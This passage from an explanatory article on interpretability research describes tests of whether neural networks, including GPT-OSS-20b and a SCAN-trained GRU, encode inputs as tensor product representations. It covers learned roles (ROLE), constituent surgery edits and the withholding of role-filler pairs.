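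This experiment answers the objection about the new decoder because no part of it was trained to read the vectors for the test. GPT-OSS's weights were fixed from the start, and the decomposition networks were trained only to match its vectors, not to produce correct answers. The model also had no other source of information about the problem, since the instructions and worked examples are the same in every prompt. Replacing the vectors at every layer kept GPT-OSS from rebuilding its usual ones from the original words.

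Because of the prompt format, GPT-OSS had to generate a formatting marker before the answer, and this marker is the same for every problem. The fitted vectors at the end of the prompt therefore didn't have to supply the answer's first word directly. The model's own attention had to retrieve what it needed from the fitted vectors.

The training objective makes it unlikely that the role scheme adds a grammatical analysis to the fitted vectors that is absent from GPT-OSS. A program labels "spy" as the subject noun before the decomposition network produces any vectors. But if GPT-OSS's vectors didn't distinguish subjects from objects, giving the two roles different codes would increase the error, so the decomposition network would learn similar vectors for both.

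The result doesn't show whether GPT-OSS uses each binding separately, because McCoy and colleagues replaced all of them at once. They address that question by editing individual bindings. Similar accuracy also doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, because GPT-OSS gets about a quarter of the syllogisms wrong with its own vectors and could make different mistakes with the fitted ones.

### The cost and scope of the experiment

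Six tasks, five role schemes, 25 layers and five repetitions required 3,750 decomposition networks. This helps to explain why the analysis took 3,000 hours of computing and why McCoy and colleagues analysed only one model in this way. That model, GPT-OSS-20b, is small by 2026 standards, and the full-stop results for the other six models don't show that they would pass the same test.

Each task had its own decomposition networks, with their own filler and role vectors, so the fitted vector for "spy" in the passive task need not resemble the one in the present-tense task, even at the same layer. The results therefore support a separate TPR for each task, but they do not yet show that GPT-OSS uses a single code for English sentences in general. Fitting one set of networks to all three sentence tasks would test for a shared code.

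All the problems came from templates or small grammars, and a short conventional program could solve any of them. Ordinary language also involves idioms, vague meanings and guesses from context, and a sum of discrete bindings may describe a model's vectors for it less well. The prompts had GPT-OSS give its final answer immediately, without the written reasoning it normally produces first. In normal use, the model draws heavily on text it has written itself, and the experiment didn't replace any vectors for such text.

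The hand-written parsers are probably the greatest obstacle to extending the test. For the syllogisms, the parser has to identify roles such as "quantifier in the third possible conclusion". For the programs, it has to record which function a token belongs to, whether that function comes first or second, and where the token appears in the function's definition. Researchers can write such rules when they have designed the inputs, but for a newspaper article or a long conversation, nobody knows what all the roles would be.

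## Learning the roles instead of positing them

When nobody knows what the roles are, the decomposition network can learn them along with its other parameters. Soulos and colleagues built a version called ROLE (for "Role Learner") that does this using only the inputs and the target model's vector for each one. ROLE worked much better than any hand-written role scheme they tried on a recurrent network that none of those schemes fitted well.

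### How ROLE assigns a role

ROLE keeps most of the decomposition network, including the filler vectors, the tensor product and the final linear map. The new part is a small recurrent network, an LSTM, that reads the input and chooses a role for each item:

1. The LSTM reads the filler vectors and produces a hidden state for each item.
2. A further layer turns that hidden state into a set of weights, one for each role in a dictionary of fixed size. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
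3. The item's role vector is the average of the dictionary's role vectors, using those weights.
4. ROLE takes the tensor product of each item's filler and role vectors, adds up the results and applies the linear map.

If a_tk is the weight that item t gives to role k, and r_k is that role's vector, then

fitted vector = W · flatten(Σ_t f_t ⊗ (Σ_k a_tk r_k)) + b

Training minimises the mean squared error by adjusting the LSTM, the dictionary, the filler vectors, W, and b. The LSTM can read in both directions, so a word's role can depend on the words before and after it.

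### Pushing the weights towards single roles

In a true TPR with discrete roles, all of an item's weight would go to one role. Without that restriction, a good fit would mean little. A dictionary of 50 roles leaves 49 weights free to vary for each word, and the LSTM, which has read the whole input, could use them to encode almost any information about that input.

Soulos and colleagues therefore add three penalties to the error, all multiplied by an adjustable strength λ:

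- R₁ = Σ_t Σ_k a_tk (1 − a_tk)
- R₂ = −Σ_t Σ_k a_tk²
- R₃ = Σ_k (s_k (1 − s_k))², where s_k is the total weight that all the items in the input give to role k

R₁ and R₂ are lowest when each item's weight is all on one role. R₃ is lowest when every role's total is 0 or 1, so that no role holds more than one item. The table shows the penalties for a two-word input and a dictionary of two roles.

| Weights for word 1 | Weights for word 2 | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ |
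|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | −2 | 4 |

Only R₃ penalizes the last row, where both words have the same role. R₁ and R₂ always differ by the number of words, because each word's weights add up to 1. Soulos and colleagues report that using both helps training, but this is mathematically the same as using one of them at double strength.

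The role vectors in ROLE also have a fixed length. Otherwise, the model could keep the penalties low by giving a role a tiny weight and a very long vector.

None of the penalties limits how many roles ROLE uses across the whole dataset. If anything, R₃ encourages ROLE to use more roles, because an input with nine words needs nine roles to avoid the penalty. The only firm limit is the size of the dictionary.

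### A check on networks with known roles

In early versions of the paper, Soulos and colleagues tested ROLE on two networks that reproduced sequences of digits. The networks' encoders were TPRs by design, so the correct roles were known. The researchers compared the learned roles with the correct ones using the V-measure, which is 1 when two groupings of the same items agree perfectly.

| True roles | Network's accuracy | Substitution accuracy with ROLE | V-measure |
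|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Tree-position | 98.62% | 98.61% | 0.815 |

ROLE recovered the left-to-right roles exactly. For the tree, its vectors worked as well as the network's own, but its roles only partly matched the true ones. So when the true roles are unknown, a nearly perfect fit does not show that the learned roles are the ones the network uses.

### The SCAN task

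The main experiment used SCAN, a set of artificial commands that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni designed in 2018 to test whether networks generalise systematically. The network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions.

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump twice | JUMP JUMP |
| jump opposite left | LEFT LEFT JUMP |
| jump around left | LEFT JUMP LEFT JUMP LEFT JUMP LEFT JUMP |
| run and jump left | RUN LEFT JUMP |
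| run after jump left | LEFT JUMP RUN |

LEFT means "turn left". The 20,910 possible commands have up to nine words each. All but 102 join two simpler commands with "and" or "after", and "after" means the network must carry out the second command first.

The target model was a GRU encoder and decoder. The decoder received only the encoder's final hidden state, which had 100 entries, so that vector had to hold the whole command. The network translated 98.47% of the test commands correctly.

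Soulos and colleagues gave ROLE a dictionary of 50 roles and measured substitution accuracy in three ways. The "continuous" test uses the soft weights, as in training. The "snapped" test gives each word only its highest-weighted role, without any retraining. For the "discrete" test, they used those highest-weighted roles as labels and trained an ordinary decomposition network on them from scratch. Soulos and colleagues give these averages over three runs:

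| Roles | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned, continuous | 94.83% |
| Learned, discrete | 92.44% |
| Learned, snapped | 81.71% |
| Wickelroles | 44.00% |
| Bidirectional | 10.72% |
| Right-to-left | 6.96% |
| Left-to-right | 6.68% |
| Bag-of-words | 4.52% |
| Tree-position | 4.31% |

The discrete result matters most because discrete roles remove any information that the soft weights might have carried, yet the score falls by only 2.4 percentage points. The snapped score is lower and less stable, with a standard deviation of 7 points, probably because the rest of ROLE had adapted to small leftover weights that snapping removes. Since retraining recovers most of the loss, the discrete roles themselves can't be its main cause.

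ROLE used only 16 of its 50 roles. SCAN has 13 words, so the discrete fit has at most 16 × 13 = 208 role-filler pairs, each with a fixed vector. For 92% of the commands, the decoder produces the correct translation from the sum of a few of these vectors and a constant. Bidirectional roles do far worse even though commands of up to nine words require 45 of them, so the number of roles doesn't explain ROLE's success.

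### Why the hand-written roles failed

Bidirectional roles fail here even though they preserve every word's position. "Run" has the same bidirectional role in "run and jump left" and "run after jump left", so it must contribute the same vector to both. ROLE gives it different roles in the two commands. The GRU processes "run" before "and" or "after", so it apparently changes how it stores "run" once the later word determines which action comes first.

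None of the hand-written schemes fitted the two-way network that copied digits in the 2018 study, possibly because its roles depended on the digits themselves. The SCAN network shows that a trained network can have such roles, and that they can make every purely positional scheme fail. Wickelroles, which depend on neighbouring words, were the best of the hand-written schemes for SCAN. Fitting ROLE to the two-way network would be a natural next test.

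### Reading the learned roles

ROLE labels its roles only with numbers from 1 to 50, so someone still has to work out what they mean. Soulos and colleagues examined the roles assigned to the training commands and wrote rules to predict them. The table shows the roles and rules for "jump around left after walk thrice".

| Word | Role | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| jump | 11 | First word of the command before "after" |
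| around | 36 | Second-to-last word of the command before "after" |
| left | 8 | Last word of the command before "after" |
| after | 17 | The word "after", if no other word has role 17 |
| walk | 4 | Second-to-last word of the command after "after" |
| thrice | 46 | Last word of the command after "after" |

The rules contain 47 conditions and predict every role correctly in 20,642 of the 20,910 commands, or 98.7%. They do equally well on the training and test commands, so they don't just describe the examples that Soulos and colleagues had examined.

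A role can mean different things in different kinds of command. When "walk thrice" is the whole command, "thrice" has role 2 instead of 46, and in "jump left", "jump" has role 46. Soulos and colleagues suggest that the decoder first uses the roles to identify the kind of command. For example, role 30 occurs only with the word "and", and role 17 occurs only in commands that contain "after". The decoder could then look up the relevant words, starting with the last word of each part. The last word shows whether to repeat the actions, because "twice" and "thrice" always come at the end of a part.

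This is a plausible account of how the decoder could work, but the rules describe only the encoder's vectors. Role 30 is also odd because it only ever holds "and", so it adds no information beyond the filler. Because the LSTM takes the words themselves as input, a learned role can reflect what a word is as well as where it is.

The rules are messy in other ways too. In the command after "after", the first word has role 4 if the command ends in "around right", but role 17 if it ends in "around left". A systematic scheme would have no reason to treat left and right differently. In "walk after jump around right", the rules also give role 4 to both "jump" and "around", despite the penalty for sharing a role. (The decoder can still tell which is which, since "jump" is always the action and "around" always modifies it.)

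Lake and Baroni found that networks trained on SCAN often fail on commands that differ systematically from those in training, and Soulos and colleagues think an irregular role scheme could be the reason. If so, networks that generalise better should have simpler roles, and ROLE could be used to test this. But some of the irregularity may come from ROLE itself, because its training can settle on an imperfect solution. The tree experiment also showed that ROLE can fit a network almost perfectly without recovering its true roles. Comparing the roles from several runs of ROLE on the same GRU would help, because only the irregularities that come from the GRU should recur consistently.

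They also argue that 47 conditions is surprisingly few, because the commands contain 151,688 words and each could in theory need its own rule. This comparison is very generous, since left-to-right roles would need only nine rules. The learned scheme is far simpler than memorisation but still much more complicated than anything a researcher would likely propose.

### Learned roles for ordinary sentences

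Soulos and colleagues also applied ROLE to InferSent, Skip-thought, SST and SPINN, the four sentence encoders from the 2018 study. The table compares ROLE's error with that of the best hand-written scheme for each encoder. A negative number means ROLE fitted better.

| Encoder | Best hand-written roles | Learned, continuous | Learned, discrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | Bag-of-words | −7% | +33% |
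| Skip-thought | Bag-of-words | +5% | +11% |
| SST | Tree-position | −7% | +8% |
| SPINN | Bag-of-words | −21% | −16% |

With soft weights, ROLE had the lowest error for every encoder except Skip-thought. With discrete roles, it kept this advantage only for SPINN. Soulos and colleagues conclude that the results are no evidence of compositional structure in these encoders, which agrees with the earlier finding that a bag of words described most of them about as well as any alternative.

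That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison somewhat disadvantages ROLE. The simplest way for ROLE to imitate a bag of words is to give every word the same role, which R₃ penalises. ROLE may therefore do worse than it should on a network that ignores order. SPINN is the most interesting case, because even discrete roles reduced the error by a sixth. However, we can't tell from the error alone whether the extra detail affects what a classifier does with the vectors.

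The study didn't include transformers because ROLE needs a single vector for the whole input. The 2026 work on language models found ways around this requirement, but only with hand-written roles.

### What ROLE still assumes

ROLE removes the need to guess the roles, but the researcher still makes several choices in advance, including the fillers and the maximum number of roles. In SCAN each word is one filler, so ROLE can't discover that the network treats "around left" as a single unit. The limit of 50 roles was harmless for SCAN, where ROLE left 34 unused, but ordinary text could need many more.

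If the penalty strength λ is too low, the roles stay blended, and if it is too high, the penalties can outweigh the fit. Soulos and colleagues searched for a good value each time and settled on 0.02 for SCAN and on values from 0.001 to 0.1 for the sentence encoders.

The biggest drawback of learning the roles is probably that they are harder to interpret. Researchers who write roles by hand already know what "subject" or "third from the left" means, so they can explain a good fit immediately. With ROLE, they have to work out the explanation afterwards, and it needed 47 conditions for a language of 13 words. A similar analysis of natural sentences could be much harder.

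### Why the 2026 studies returned to hand-written roles

McCoy and colleagues, a group that includes all four of ROLE's creators, deliberately went back to specifying the roles themselves. They wanted to study how a network encodes features rather than which features it encodes, so they chose tasks where they could make a good guess at the features. Learning the roles as well would have introduced the known difficulties of discovering features automatically, and a poor result could have come from the discovery process rather than the network. Zhang and McCoy give a similar reason, and add that knowing the features in advance provides correct answers to check other methods against.

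Specifying the roles by hand also makes a good fit more convincing, because the researcher chooses them without using the vectors, while ROLE learns roles that fit the vectors. But this only helps if the researcher guesses the right roles. With hand-written roles alone, the SCAN network would have scored at most 44%, and researchers might have concluded that it didn't use a TPR. McCoy and colleagues accept that extending the method to all the text that language models handle will probably require learned roles.

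### Finding subspaces without choosing roles or fillers

Another approach specifies neither roles nor fillers in advance and looks for structure in the vectors alone. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) divide a language model's vectors into subspaces, or sets of directions, that each hold one kind of information. They compare these subspaces to variables in a program. For example, one subspace might hold the previous token, which could be "the" in one input and "under" in another.

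The method relies on a variable having only one value at a time. If a subspace holds only the previous token, any two inputs with the same previous token should have nearly the same contents there, so most vectors will have a close neighbour within that subspace. If the subspace mixes two variables, a close neighbour has to match on both, which is rarer. The method therefore rotates the whole space to minimize the distance to the nearest neighbour within each subspace. It starts with many small subspaces and merges any two whose contents remain strongly related.

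Huang and Hahn first tested the method on small artificial models whose correct subspaces were known, and it came close to finding them in every case. They then tested it on GPT-2 Small, using five cases from tasks where researchers had already worked out how the model operates. In each case, the model was known to hold specific information, such as the previous token or the name of a sentence's subject. Huang and Hahn replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from another input and measured how far the effect on the output was concentrated in a few subspaces. On a scale where 0 means evenly spread and values near 1 mean highly concentrated, the method averaged 0.71, above the 0.6 that they consider satisfactory. The best alternative, which grouped features found by another unsupervised tool, averaged 0.56.

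Some of the individual results are weaker than the average. Before any adjustment for subspace size, the alternative did better in two of the five cases, including the subject's name, where it scored 0.74 against 0.50. Huang and Hahn also report scores from the best settings they found, which probably makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

The subspaces are often easy to interpret. For one occurrence of the word "a", four subspaces in the same layer held the current token, the previous token ("under"), the position in the text and the topic (licences and permission). These subspaces generally held the same kind of information in other inputs. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, one subspace affected whether the model used a fact learned in training, and another whether it used a conflicting statement in the prompt. Some small subspaces had no clear meaning. The method could not find subspaces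 with fewer than 32 dimensions, so it may miss variables with only a few possible values.

Nobody has yet established that the subspaces correspond to the roles of a TPR, and McCoy and colleagues leave the question to future work. "Previous token" looks very much like a role, and the token itself like its filler, but "topic" is hard to see as a position that a word could fill. The subspaces and the roles could differ even in a network that uses a perfect TPR, because Huang and Hahn's subspaces are always orthogonal to one another, while exact unbinding requires only that the role vectors be linearly independent.

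A TPR also makes the stronger prediction that a word uses the same filler vector in every role. If the subspaces for the current and previous tokens are roles, a single linear map should convert any word's code in one subspace into its code in the other. Researchers could learn such a map from some words and test it on the rest.

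## Editing single constituents to test whether the network uses them

Replacing a whole vector with its fitted version shows that a network can work from the fitted version, but it doesn't show that the parts of the vector matter separately. A decoder could respond to each vector as a single pattern and still give the right output whenever the fitted vector was close enough to the original. Soulos and colleagues therefore asked whether each word in the fitted TPR has the effect on the output that it should. They connect this question to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, which required each constituent to have effects of its own.

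Constituent surgery tests whether a network uses a particular role-filler pair by changing that pair in the network's vector and leaving the others unchanged. If the network uses the pair, its output should change as though that part of the input had been different.

### Why one code can replace another

Surgery works because a TPR is a sum. With left-to-right roles, the fitted vector for the list Q M Z is

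TPR(Q, M, Z) = code(first: Q) + code(second: M) + code(third: Z) + b

where code(third: Z) is W · flatten(Z ⊗ third), the contribution of that one pair. Subtracting the last code and adding another gives the vector for a different list:

TPR(Q, M, Z) − code(third: Z) + code(third: U) = TPR(Q, M, U)

In the small example from the start, the code for "cat, dog" had the rows (2, 0) and (4, 3). Subtracting "dog" in second position, which is (0, 0) and (3, 3), leaves (2, 0) and (1, 0). Adding "cat" in second position, which is (2, 2) and (1, 1), gives (4, 2) and (2, 1), the code for "cat, cat". All four numbers have changed, although only one word has. Surgery doesn't require particular entries of a vector to store particular words.

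For a TPR this is just algebra. For a trained network it is a prediction, because the edit starts from the network's own vector:

target(Q, M, Z) − code(third: Z) + code(third: U) should act as target(Q, M, U)

The prediction can fail because the fit is never exact. The network's vector for Q M Z equals the fitted vector plus a remainder that the TPR does not capture. After the edit, the fitted part represents Q M U, but the remainder still comes from Q M Z. If the decoder relies on the remainder, it should give the old answer or a garbled one.

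The main advantage of surgery over the substitution test is that it edits the network's own encoding, including the remainder that the fit doesn't capture. It therefore tests whether the edit works with the remainder still present. Making the same edit to a fitted vector would leave out the remainder and only produce another fitted vector, which the substitution test already covers.

### Five edits to one command

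Soulos and colleagues first tried surgery on their SCAN network, which translates commands into actions. They had already used ROLE to learn the network's roles, and they used their rules for predicting those roles to decide which codes to subtract and add. If changing one word altered the roles of other words, they updated the codes for those words too.

The table shows five successive edits to the vector for "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice". The network carries out the second half of the command first, and its output was correct in every row.

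| Edit | Role | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | | RIGHT RIGHT JUMP three times, then LEFT RUN twice |
| "run" to "look" | 11 | RIGHT RIGHT JUMP three times, then LEFT LOOK twice |
| "jump" to "walk" | 10 | RIGHT RIGHT WALK three times, then LEFT LOOK twice |
| "left" to "right" | 36 | RIGHT RIGHT WALK three times, then RIGHT LOOK twice |
| "twice" to "thrice" | 8 | RIGHT RIGHT WALK three times, then RIGHT LOOK three times |
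| "opposite" to "around" | 17 | RIGHT WALK twelve times, then RIGHT LOOK three times |

The last edit changes one word but doubles the output from 15 actions to 30. By then, five of the eight words differ from the original command, but the part of the vector that the TPR does not capture still comes from that command.

In the workshop version of their paper, Soulos and colleagues report that the network's accuracy was 98.5% with no edits and stayed above 83% for any number of successive edits. They counted a series as correct only if the output was right after every step. Some loss is unsurprising, since replacing the whole vector with a fit based on the same discrete roles had reduced accuracy to 92%.

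These edits tested only part of the role scheme. Soulos and colleagues exchanged words only within a grammatical category, such as one action for another. They never replaced "and" or "after", because those words change many other roles. The experiment shows that the decoder reads individual words from the vector, but it doesn't test edits that rearrange the command.

### Letter lists and full stops

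McCoy and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on the networks that copied, reversed or interleaved letters. For example, a reversing network given W X C should output C X W, and replacing the code for C with the code for D in the same role should change the output to D X W. They ran 1,000 edits and found near-perfect accuracy for the MLPs, GRUs and bottleneck transformers on all three tasks. They left out the standard transformer because they had modelled each of its vectors as a single role-filler pair, so an edit would have overwritten the whole vector.

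The codes came from fits with bidirectional roles. Replacing one letter with another keeps the list the same length, so every other letter keeps its role. Deleting a letter would be a harder test, because it would change the role of every remaining letter.

The test on the full stops in the seven language models used lists of five nouns and sentences made of two simple clauses joined by "and". New decoders and decomposition networks were trained on these fixed forms, and then one noun in each list or sentence was replaced. The decoders' accuracy was high, and in all cases close to their accuracy on unedited vectors. Because the decoders are separate networks, this doesn't show that the language models use the constituents.

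### Changing a filler in GPT-OSS

GPT-OSS itself produces the output, so edits can test what the model uses. The edits are also more complicated because, under the best-fitting role scheme, a word is encoded in the vector of every later token as well as its own. To change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", McCoy and colleagues edit every vector from "spy" onwards, at all layers. In the vector for "helped", for example, they subtract "spy" in the role "subject noun – verb" and add "astronaut" in the same role.

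For example, GPT-OSS reads the arithmetic problem −2 + 3 × −4, whose answer is −14. The edit replaces 3 with 8 in the vector for that digit and in every later vector. If the edit works, the model should answer −2 + 8 × −4 = −34. None of the codes contains −34, so the model has to compute it from the edited vectors.

This is a demanding test because the remainder could retain intermediate results. If GPT-OSS had already computed 3 × −4 = −12 while reading the problem, some trace of −12 would survive the edit and could shift the answer back towards −14. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time, which suggests that the model either does little of the multiplication in advance or doesn't need the result.

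### Changing a role

Surgery can also move a filler to a different role. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", "polite" is an adjective in the object. McCoy and colleagues subtract the code for "polite" as an object adjective and add the code for "polite" as a subject adjective. GPT-OSS should then behave as if its input were "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

Moving a longer phrase requires many such changes at once and can affect the grammar of the output. Suppose the task is to put "The spies avoided the poet who helped the tutor" into the present tense. The correct answer contains "the poet who helps". If the edit moves the relative clause to the subject, the answer should contain "the spies who help". GPT-OSS can't produce this by moving a finished phrase, because the verb has to become plural to agree with its new subject.

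The table gives the accuracies that McCoy and colleagues report for ten edits in GPT-OSS.

| What changes | Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | A number in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Filler | A letter in a Python list | 0.99 |
| Filler | How many times a function repeats a list | 1.00 |
| Filler | Which function the program calls | 0.95 |
| Filler | Which list the program passes to the function | 0.96 |
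| Role | Two numbers in an arithmetic problem trade places | 0.978 |
| Role | A letter moves from one Python list to the other | 0.950 |
| Role | An adjective moves from object to subject | 0.980 |
| Role | A prepositional phrase moves from object to subject | 0.892 |
| Role | A relative clause moves from object to subject | 0.958 |

Mean accuracy over all 31 kinds of edit was 0.903, with 100 edits of each kind. The ten in the table average about 0.96, so the others must average less, around 0.87 if each row is one of the 31 kinds. That is still far above what we would expect if the codes were unrelated to how the model works. Some of the failures may be mistakes that GPT-OSS would make without any editing.

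GPT-OSS uses position only to adjust the queries and keys in attention, whereas the original transformer added a vector for each position to its input. GPT-OSS must therefore have learned to put the information about position in its vectors, so role edits change learned information rather than a position label that the designers built in.

### Editing one token or all of them

The word "spy" may leave a trace in every later vector. To test whether these traces matter, McCoy and colleagues repeated the edits but changed only the vectors of the edited word's own token. These local edits generally worked almost as well as the complete ones when they replaced a filler, but accuracy dropped substantially when they changed a role.

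The difference makes sense given how the model can retrieve information. When GPT-OSS needs to write the subject, it can retrieve the word from the subject's token, so the copies of "spy" in later vectors may have little influence. But a word's position is a relation to the rest of the sentence. If "polite" now has the role of subject adjective but the vector for "tourists" still encodes it as a modifier of the object, the model has conflicting information.

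McCoy and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly at that word's own token and spreads information about structure over many tokens. The successful filler edits are therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis that each vector encodes all the earlier words, because most of them would have worked even if the hypothesis were false, and the role edits are better evidence for it.

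### Sentence structure or word order

Moving "polite" from the object to the subject also moves it closer to the start of the sentence, so the edit could succeed by changing the word's linear position rather than its grammatical role. This concern is serious because roles based on linear order fit GPT-OSS almost as well as grammatical roles did on the sentence tasks.

Order and structure can come apart, as in these two sentences:

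- The spy near the poet helped the tutor.
- The spy helped the poet near the tutor.

In both sentences, "poet" is the fifth word from the left and the fourth from the right. But it belongs to a phrase inside the subject in the first sentence and is the object in the second. A code based only on linear position would not distinguish the two cases.

McCoy and colleagues used this kind of difference to compare matched and mismatched edits in the passive and present-tense tasks. A matched edit is consistent with the sentence's grammatical structure. A mismatched edit is consistent with the linear order but uses the wrong grammatical role, such as a subject role for something in the object. If GPT-OSS encoded only linear order, both kinds of edit should always work. If it encoded only grammatical structure, matched edits should always work and mismatched ones never should.

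With prepositional phrases, the results were very close to the structural prediction. Matched edits worked 94% to 100% of the time, and mismatched edits at most 7%. With relative clauses, matched edits also worked well, but some mismatched edits worked far more often than they would if the code were purely structural. One type worked 53% of the time in the passive task, and two others worked 38% and 39% of the time in the tense task.

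McCoy and colleagues conclude from the experiment that their edits are sensitive to sentence structure. This is right for prepositional phrases. A purely linear account also fails for relative clauses, since it predicts 100% success in every case, but the 53% success rate is about as far from the structural prediction as from the linear one. The result also depends on the direction of the mismatch. In the same passive condition, using object roles where subject roles belonged worked 53% of the time, while the reverse worked only 7% of the time. GPT-OSS may combine grammatical and linear information in relative clauses, or the decomposition network may have learned codes for these clauses that don't separate subject from object cleanly.

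### Other ways of intervening on a network

Researchers had been editing networks' vectors long before 2026, mostly with methods that use vectors from other inputs. In activation patching, they run the network on a second input and copy part of its internal state into the first run. To change "spy" to "astronaut", they could run the model on "The astronaut helped the poet" and copy the vectors for "astronaut" into the original run. In steering, they add a vector that encourages some behaviour. They often make this vector by averaging the network's vectors for many examples with a desired property.

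In surgery, researchers instead calculate the change from the filler vectors, the role vectors and W, without running the network on the new input. They can state in advance exactly how every number in the vector should change, so surgery tests the TPR hypothesis directly. A successful patch shows that the copied vectors contain something that matters, but it doesn't require a theory of how they encode it. Surgery needs such a theory, with roles for every token and a close fit, before anyone can make an edit. Patching is therefore much easier to apply to text that nobody knows how to parse into roles.

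Distributed alignment search is closer to surgery, because it also bases its edits on a general analysis of the network's vector space. However, it trains its analysis model directly to make interventions work. Surgery uses a decomposition network trained only to reproduce vectors, so a successful edit confirms a prediction that the fitting procedure didn't optimise for.

### What a successful edit leaves open

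In GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues edit all 25 layers together, so the result doesn't show which layers use a given pair. The model might use the part of the vector that encodes the subject at one layer and not afterwards. Neither a successful edit nor a good fit identifies the operation that binds a filler to its role.

The most important gap in these tests is that they don't show whether the codes follow a general rule. Changing Z to U in third position requires one code for "third: Z" and another for "third: U", but the code for "third: U" needn't have anything in common with the code for "second: U". A network with atomic pair encoding could therefore pass all of these tests, as long as it added the codes for its pairs together. Even the role edits would work, because moving "polite" only means exchanging one stored code for another. Zhang and McCoy object that such a scheme fails to capture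 how concepts are related, but surgery can't reveal whether a network has that failing. To find out whether the codes follow a general rule, researchers have to test the decomposition network on pairs it never saw in training.

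## Withholding role-filler pairs to test for systematic binding

An encoding is additive if it is a sum of codes, one for each role-filler pair. It is also factorised if each code combines a reusable vector for the word with a reusable vector for the role, so that the codes for "cats" as subject and "cats" as object are built from the same "cats" vector. Systematic binding has both properties, while atomic pair encoding is only additive.

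A close fit and a successful edit are good evidence of additivity, but neither shows factorisation. To test for factorisation, McCoy and colleagues leave certain role-filler pairs out when they train the decomposition network, then measure how well it predicts their codes. If "cats" is never a subject in the training sentences, a network that has learned a general rule can still predict the missing code from what it has learned about "cats" in other roles and about other subjects, but a network that has only learned a list of unrelated codes can't.

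### How a TPR can store unrelated codes

The decomposition network's codes need not be related, even though it computes each one from a filler vector and a role vector. For example, the fillers and roles could be one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Let cat = (1, 0), dog = (0, 1), first = (1, 0) and second = (0, 1).

| Pair | Flattened tensor product | Result of multiplying by W |
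|---|---|---|
| cat in first position | (1, 0, 0, 0) | First column of W |
| cat in second position | (0, 1, 0, 0) | Second column of W |
| dog in first position | (0, 0, 1, 0) | Third column of W |
| dog in second position | (0, 0, 0, 1) | Fourth column of W |

Each role-filler pair has its own column of W, and the columns can contain any numbers, so the decomposition network becomes a lookup table with a separate code for every pair. If "dog" is never in second position during training, that pair's column is always multiplied by zero and keeps its random starting values.

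The same thing can happen whenever the filler vectors have at least as many entries as there are fillers, and the role vectors at least as many entries as there are roles. Several of the fits to language models met this condition. For lists of five nouns, the filler vectors had 300 entries for 300 nouns, and the role vectors had 100 entries for five positions.

The letter experiments fell just short of it, with 20 entries per vector for 26 letters and 21 bidirectional roles. But the decomposition network still had nearly enough parameters to store every code separately. There are 26 × 21 = 546 possible pairs, and the target model's vectors have 64 entries, so separate codes would take 546 × 64 = 34,944 numbers. The decomposition network has 26,604:

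| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filler vectors | 26 × 20 | 520 |
| Role vectors | 21 × 20 | 420 |
| W | 400 × 64 | 25,600 |
| b | 64 | 64 |
| Total | | 26,604 |

That is 76% of the number needed for unrelated codes, which is only a mild constraint. Multiplying fillers by roles doesn't force the codes to share structure unless the vectors have too few dimensions to keep every pair separate.

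In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) ran into the same issue with OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had read the state of the board from the model's vectors using 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states (empty, or held by either player). Lee and colleagues instead combined a vector for the square with a vector for its state. When the square vectors had 64 entries, one for each square, the result was almost identical to the 192 directions, and they describe it as a simple reparameterisation.

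Accuracy was still nearly perfect with 52 entries for squares and two for states, which took 58% as many parameters. However, most of that saving comes from a redundancy in the original method. Adding the same vector to all three of a square's directions never changes the prediction, so two directions per square, or 128 in total, are enough. Compared with those 128, the saving is only 14%, which is modest evidence of shared structure, and withholding pairs tests for that structure more directly.

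### Choosing which pairs to withhold

McCoy and colleagues withhold pairs only from the decomposition network. They train the target model on these pairs as usual, because they want to learn how it encodes familiar pairs. Withholding pairs this way doesn't test whether the target model can handle new combinations.

In the letter experiments, the decomposition network was never trained on A in first position, B in second, and so on up to F in sixth. With bidirectional roles, withholding only "B, second of six" might not be enough, because a network that encodes position from the left would give B almost the same code in "second of five", and the decomposition network could learn the code from that pair. The researchers therefore kept B out of second position in lists of every length. They also kept it out of fifth position from the right, and they tested only on lists of six letters, where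 the two positions coincide.

For language models, they prevented similar leaks by using fixed sentence templates. In varied sentences, a noun withheld as the subject might still appear in the same linear position with another grammatical role. In the passive task, every subject and every object had the same form as "the librarian behind the painter who advised the reporter". Withholding a noun from one of the six noun positions therefore withheld a noun-role pair whether the model used linear or grammatical roles. The drawback is that these tests cover a much narrower range of sentences than the earlier fits.

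### What guessing could achieve

A score on withheld pairs should be compared with the best score a network could get if its codes for role-filler pairs were unrelated. Suppose a network copies A M C D Q W, and the decomposition network has never seen A in first position, C in third or D in fourth. The most generous assumption is that the decoder can place M, Q and W correctly and can tell that A, C and D are present, but not where they go. Three letters can fill three gaps in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, and only one is right, so guessing succeeds a sixth of the time. With *n* withheld pairs, the baseline is 1/*n*!.

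| Withheld pairs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 100% | 50% | 16.7% | 4.2% | 0.8% |

Withholding a single pair is uninformative, because the decoder could place the leftover letter by elimination. With more pairs withheld, guessing is unlikely to succeed. A decoder guessing two missing letters from the whole alphabet would be right, on average, only once in 676 attempts.

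However, this baseline is too low for arithmetic, because some swaps don't change the answer, such as swapping 2 and 3 in 2 × 3 + 4. If each pair of positions is equally common, placing two withheld numbers at random in an expression of this form gives the right answer two-thirds of the time, not half. With three withheld numbers, the figure is a third instead of a sixth.

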